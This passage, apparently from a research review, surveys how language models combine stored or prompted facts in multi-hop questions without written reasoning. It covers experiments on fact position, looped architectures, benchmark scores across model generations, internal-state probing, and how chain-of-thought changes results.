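Their evidence doesn't fully support their broader summary that composition works as long as one of the two facts is natural, because they tested only chains in which the invented fact came first.

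### Why knowing both facts is not enough

The position of the unfamiliar fact turns out to be important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts made of symbols. The training data contained every single fact, but used only some of them in combined questions. The researchers then tested the model on new combinations:

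| First fact used in combined training questions? | Second fact used in them? | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model could therefore use a fact that was absent from the combined training questions as the first step, but not as the second. To explain this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined what each layer does. A model processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, and by the fifth of the eight this one had formed an internal representation of the bridge entity. When it answered a single question, the lower layers had already found the answer by that point, and the upper layers only converted it into output. For a combined question, the upper layers also have to look up a second fact, starting from the representation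 of the bridge entity. They had been trained to do this only for the facts in the combined training questions.

In the La La Land example, a model might learn to produce "Bernd Eichinger" after reading the words "Summit Entertainment". The combined question doesn't contain those words, so the model can use this knowledge only if it has also learned to find the founder from its own internal representation of the company.

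This account fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. When both facts were invented, the model had never used the second one, Hay's birthplace, in a combined question. When only the first was invented, the second was a fact about something like Scala, which the model had probably seen in many contexts. If the account is right, composition should also fail when only the second fact is invented, as when a model has to use an invented fact about a real person. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also suggests that practice matters. The paper asked models for the birthday of a person's friend. In most settings, the models almost always failed for people held out of the combined training questions, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

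Zhang, Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by looping the model, which means passing the information through the same layers twice. The same layers then look up both facts, so the model does not need to learn each fact in two forms. The looped model succeeded on all four kinds of combination.

Looping alone may not be enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested an ordinary looped model on combined questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any combined training question, and it answered almost none of them. They then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as a word in the input. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When the models were instead trained to predict every word, as real language models are, accuracy rose and then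 fell. The decline came from the second hop, although the models could still recall both facts.

### Newer models

Larger models have improved a great deal since SOCRATES. Some recent questions link facts through a number, for example by asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The table shows how often three models answer such questions without writing out the steps.

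| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt. These numbers carry no information but give the model more room to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so there is a small chance that some hidden written steps went undetected.

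If a model joins one fact to the next correctly 60% of the time, it should join three facts correctly 36% of the time (0.6²), which is close to Gemini's 34%. It should then answer about 22% of four-hop questions correctly (0.6³), but Gemini and every other model tested scored at or near chance on them. The models of early 2026 therefore seem to have had a fairly sharp limit at three hops, in addition to the gradual loss at each step.

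GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, passed that limit on some questions. One question starts from Belgrade's international airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with 30% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. These are a few hand-written questions, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of how often it does it.

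Astra is reportedly a looped model. That could help explain the improvement, given what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in their small looped model, but Astra also differs from earlier models in other ways.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff found the same trend with a broader measure in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other areas, without allowing written reasoning, and estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and if that trend continued it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. Estimates for Astra range widely, from eight minutes to an hour, because it gets almost everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves too few hard tasks to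 measure it.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

The improvement depends on where the facts are. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, built chains of one to six Wikidata facts and asked about them in three ways, always without written steps:

- In the memory condition, the model received only the question, and the researchers used only chains whose single facts it knew.
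- In the prompt condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 false chains that used the same relations.
- In the combined condition, the prompt stated the facts under their real names, again among 16 other chains, so the model could also draw on memory.

The tests covered open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. With the facts in the prompt, every model correctly answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. From memory, the models correctly answered only 37–64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of the four-hop ones.

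The memory scores may be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that should be connected only through a third, but they did not search training text for the two appearing together, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues had. One of their examples asks when the director of *Jaws* was born. Many documents about Steven Spielberg probably contain both the film and the year, so a model could have learned to associate them without combining the two facts.

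Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. Kimi answered 81% of four-hop questions, 58% of five-hop questions and 29% of six-hop questions. At six hops, real names raised the models' scores from 4–29% to 36–71%, although they scored only 2–6% from memory alone. Models that could use both memory and the prompt therefore scored much higher than the sum of their scores with each alone. A model may recall one part of a chain and read another, or use what it knows to discard some false chains.

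A separate test gives a model lookup tables and requires it to follow a chain through them. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right only 9–40% of the time, although they could nearly always name a direct neighbour. Choosing a point at random would be right about 15% of the time, since each point has about three neighbours and each of those has about three more. The task is harder than the two-hop questions about Wikidata facts, on which scores were perfect. "Director" leads from a film to one person, whereas a link in the network leads to several points, and the model must check that its choice is not also a direct neighbour.

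Models do not automatically learn to combine facts in a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, before any training as assistants. The prompt stated three people's birth years and then, for example, that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". With three years to choose from, guessing scores 33%. The best models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning to the training data early on.

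Scores on the three datasets should be read differently depending on whether the model recalls the facts from memory or reads them in the prompt. 2WikiMultiHopQA supplies the facts as text, which makes it easier for a model to answer without writing out the steps. On a closed-book test with WebQSP or Mintaka, the same model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. If supplying the evidence then raises its score, some of the gain may come from making facts it already knew easier to combine.

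### What happens inside the model

Behavioural tests can only infer that a model used the bridge entity. Researchers have also looked for it directly in the model's internal states.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined three sizes of the LLaMA-2 model with 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured how strongly layer *l* recalls him by converting its internal state into a prediction of the next word:

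recall(*l*) = log *P*(first part of "Stevie Wonder", given the state at layer *l*).

"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" tests each hop separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To look for the first hop, it changes the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checks whether the model's recall of Stevie Wonder rises. It rose in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To look for the second hop, it artificially increases that recall and checks whether the model's output moves closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

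That last figure is weak evidence that the first hop leads to the second, because two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6). The variation between question types is more informative. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second, which fits the later finding that composition fails at the second lookup.

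The internal evidence also matches the SOCRATES scores. Yang, Kassner and colleagues could extract the bridge entity from Mistral 7B's internal states more often when it was a country than when it was a year. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a true two-hop route and a shortcut working in parallel. A model can therefore reach a single correct answer partly by combining facts and partly by recalling the answer directly.

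In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge, for longer chains, a common view among researchers of the two-hop route, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a second prompt and lets the model put its content into words. With it, they recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions of up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset.

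For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, before the answer at layer 10.1, as expected. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not resolve hops strictly in sequence. In their account, the early layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them.

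The reversal is evidence against a strict sequence, but it may have a simpler cause. A stored link between a question's subject and its answer would also make the answer appear before the bridge entities, and Liu and colleagues did not filter out questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text. In their results, when Llama 3 could recall all the single facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. In *ImplicitHop*, much larger models correctly answered at most 12% of four-hop questions from memory. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, is unlikely to be so much better at combining facts, so many of its correct four-hop answers probably skipped some of the hops.

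Extracting an entity from a layer also does not show that the model used it. Liu and colleagues therefore disturbed the early states at the end of the question, where the answer had appeared, and measured the effect on the output. In GPT-J this had a stronger effect than disturbing the states at the question's subject, but in Llama 3 the effect was much weaker. The early answer seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model. Repeating the experiment on SOCRATES-style questions would help distinguish shortcuts from a different way of combining facts.

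### When the model writes out the steps

Models do much better when they can write out the intermediate steps. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the combined questions correctly when it could write them out and 7.6% when it could not. Almost no questions went from right to wrong when it wrote the steps, and the type of bridge entity mattered much less. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two invented facts in writing, but never internally. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97% of the number-linked questions right with written reasoning.

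This is probably because writing out the intermediate answer splits a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Once the model has written "Summit Entertainment", those words are part of its input, and finding the founder is the same task as answering a single question about Summit. The upper layers no longer have to start a lookup from an internal representation.

Writing out the steps does not remove every error. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* found that, on compositional questions, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains that had the right number of hops but were partly wrong. On inference questions, where a word such as "grandfather" stands for two steps, models often continued past the answer. DeepSeek-R1 added unnecessary hops on 60% of these questions.

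These results make it hard to label a model as either a reasoner or a pattern-matcher. GPT-4o failed on most SOCRATES questions when it answered immediately because it had trouble accessing the second fact. It could clearly identify the required steps, since it carried them out when it could write. Someone who saw only the 7.6% would underestimate the model, and someone who saw only the 92.8% might wrongly assume that it combines facts just as well when it answers immediately.

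Anyone publishing a closed-book score should state whether the model could write or reason before answering. If a model from 2024 answered immediately and still scored high on questions with rare combinations of facts, that would be a reason to suspect it had stored direct links to the answers instead of combining the facts. With GPT-6 Astra, it is much more plausible that the model combined the facts internally.

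When the model writes out its steps, the tester can also check whether the answer depends on them by editing the bridge entity and letting the model continue. Suppose the model writes that Summit Entertainment distributed La La Land, and the tester replaces Summit with another company. If the model then names the other company's founder, it is using the written step. If it still answers "Bernd Eichinger", it may have corrected the false statement or used a stored link between the film and the founder. A question about an invented film would distinguish between these two explanations.
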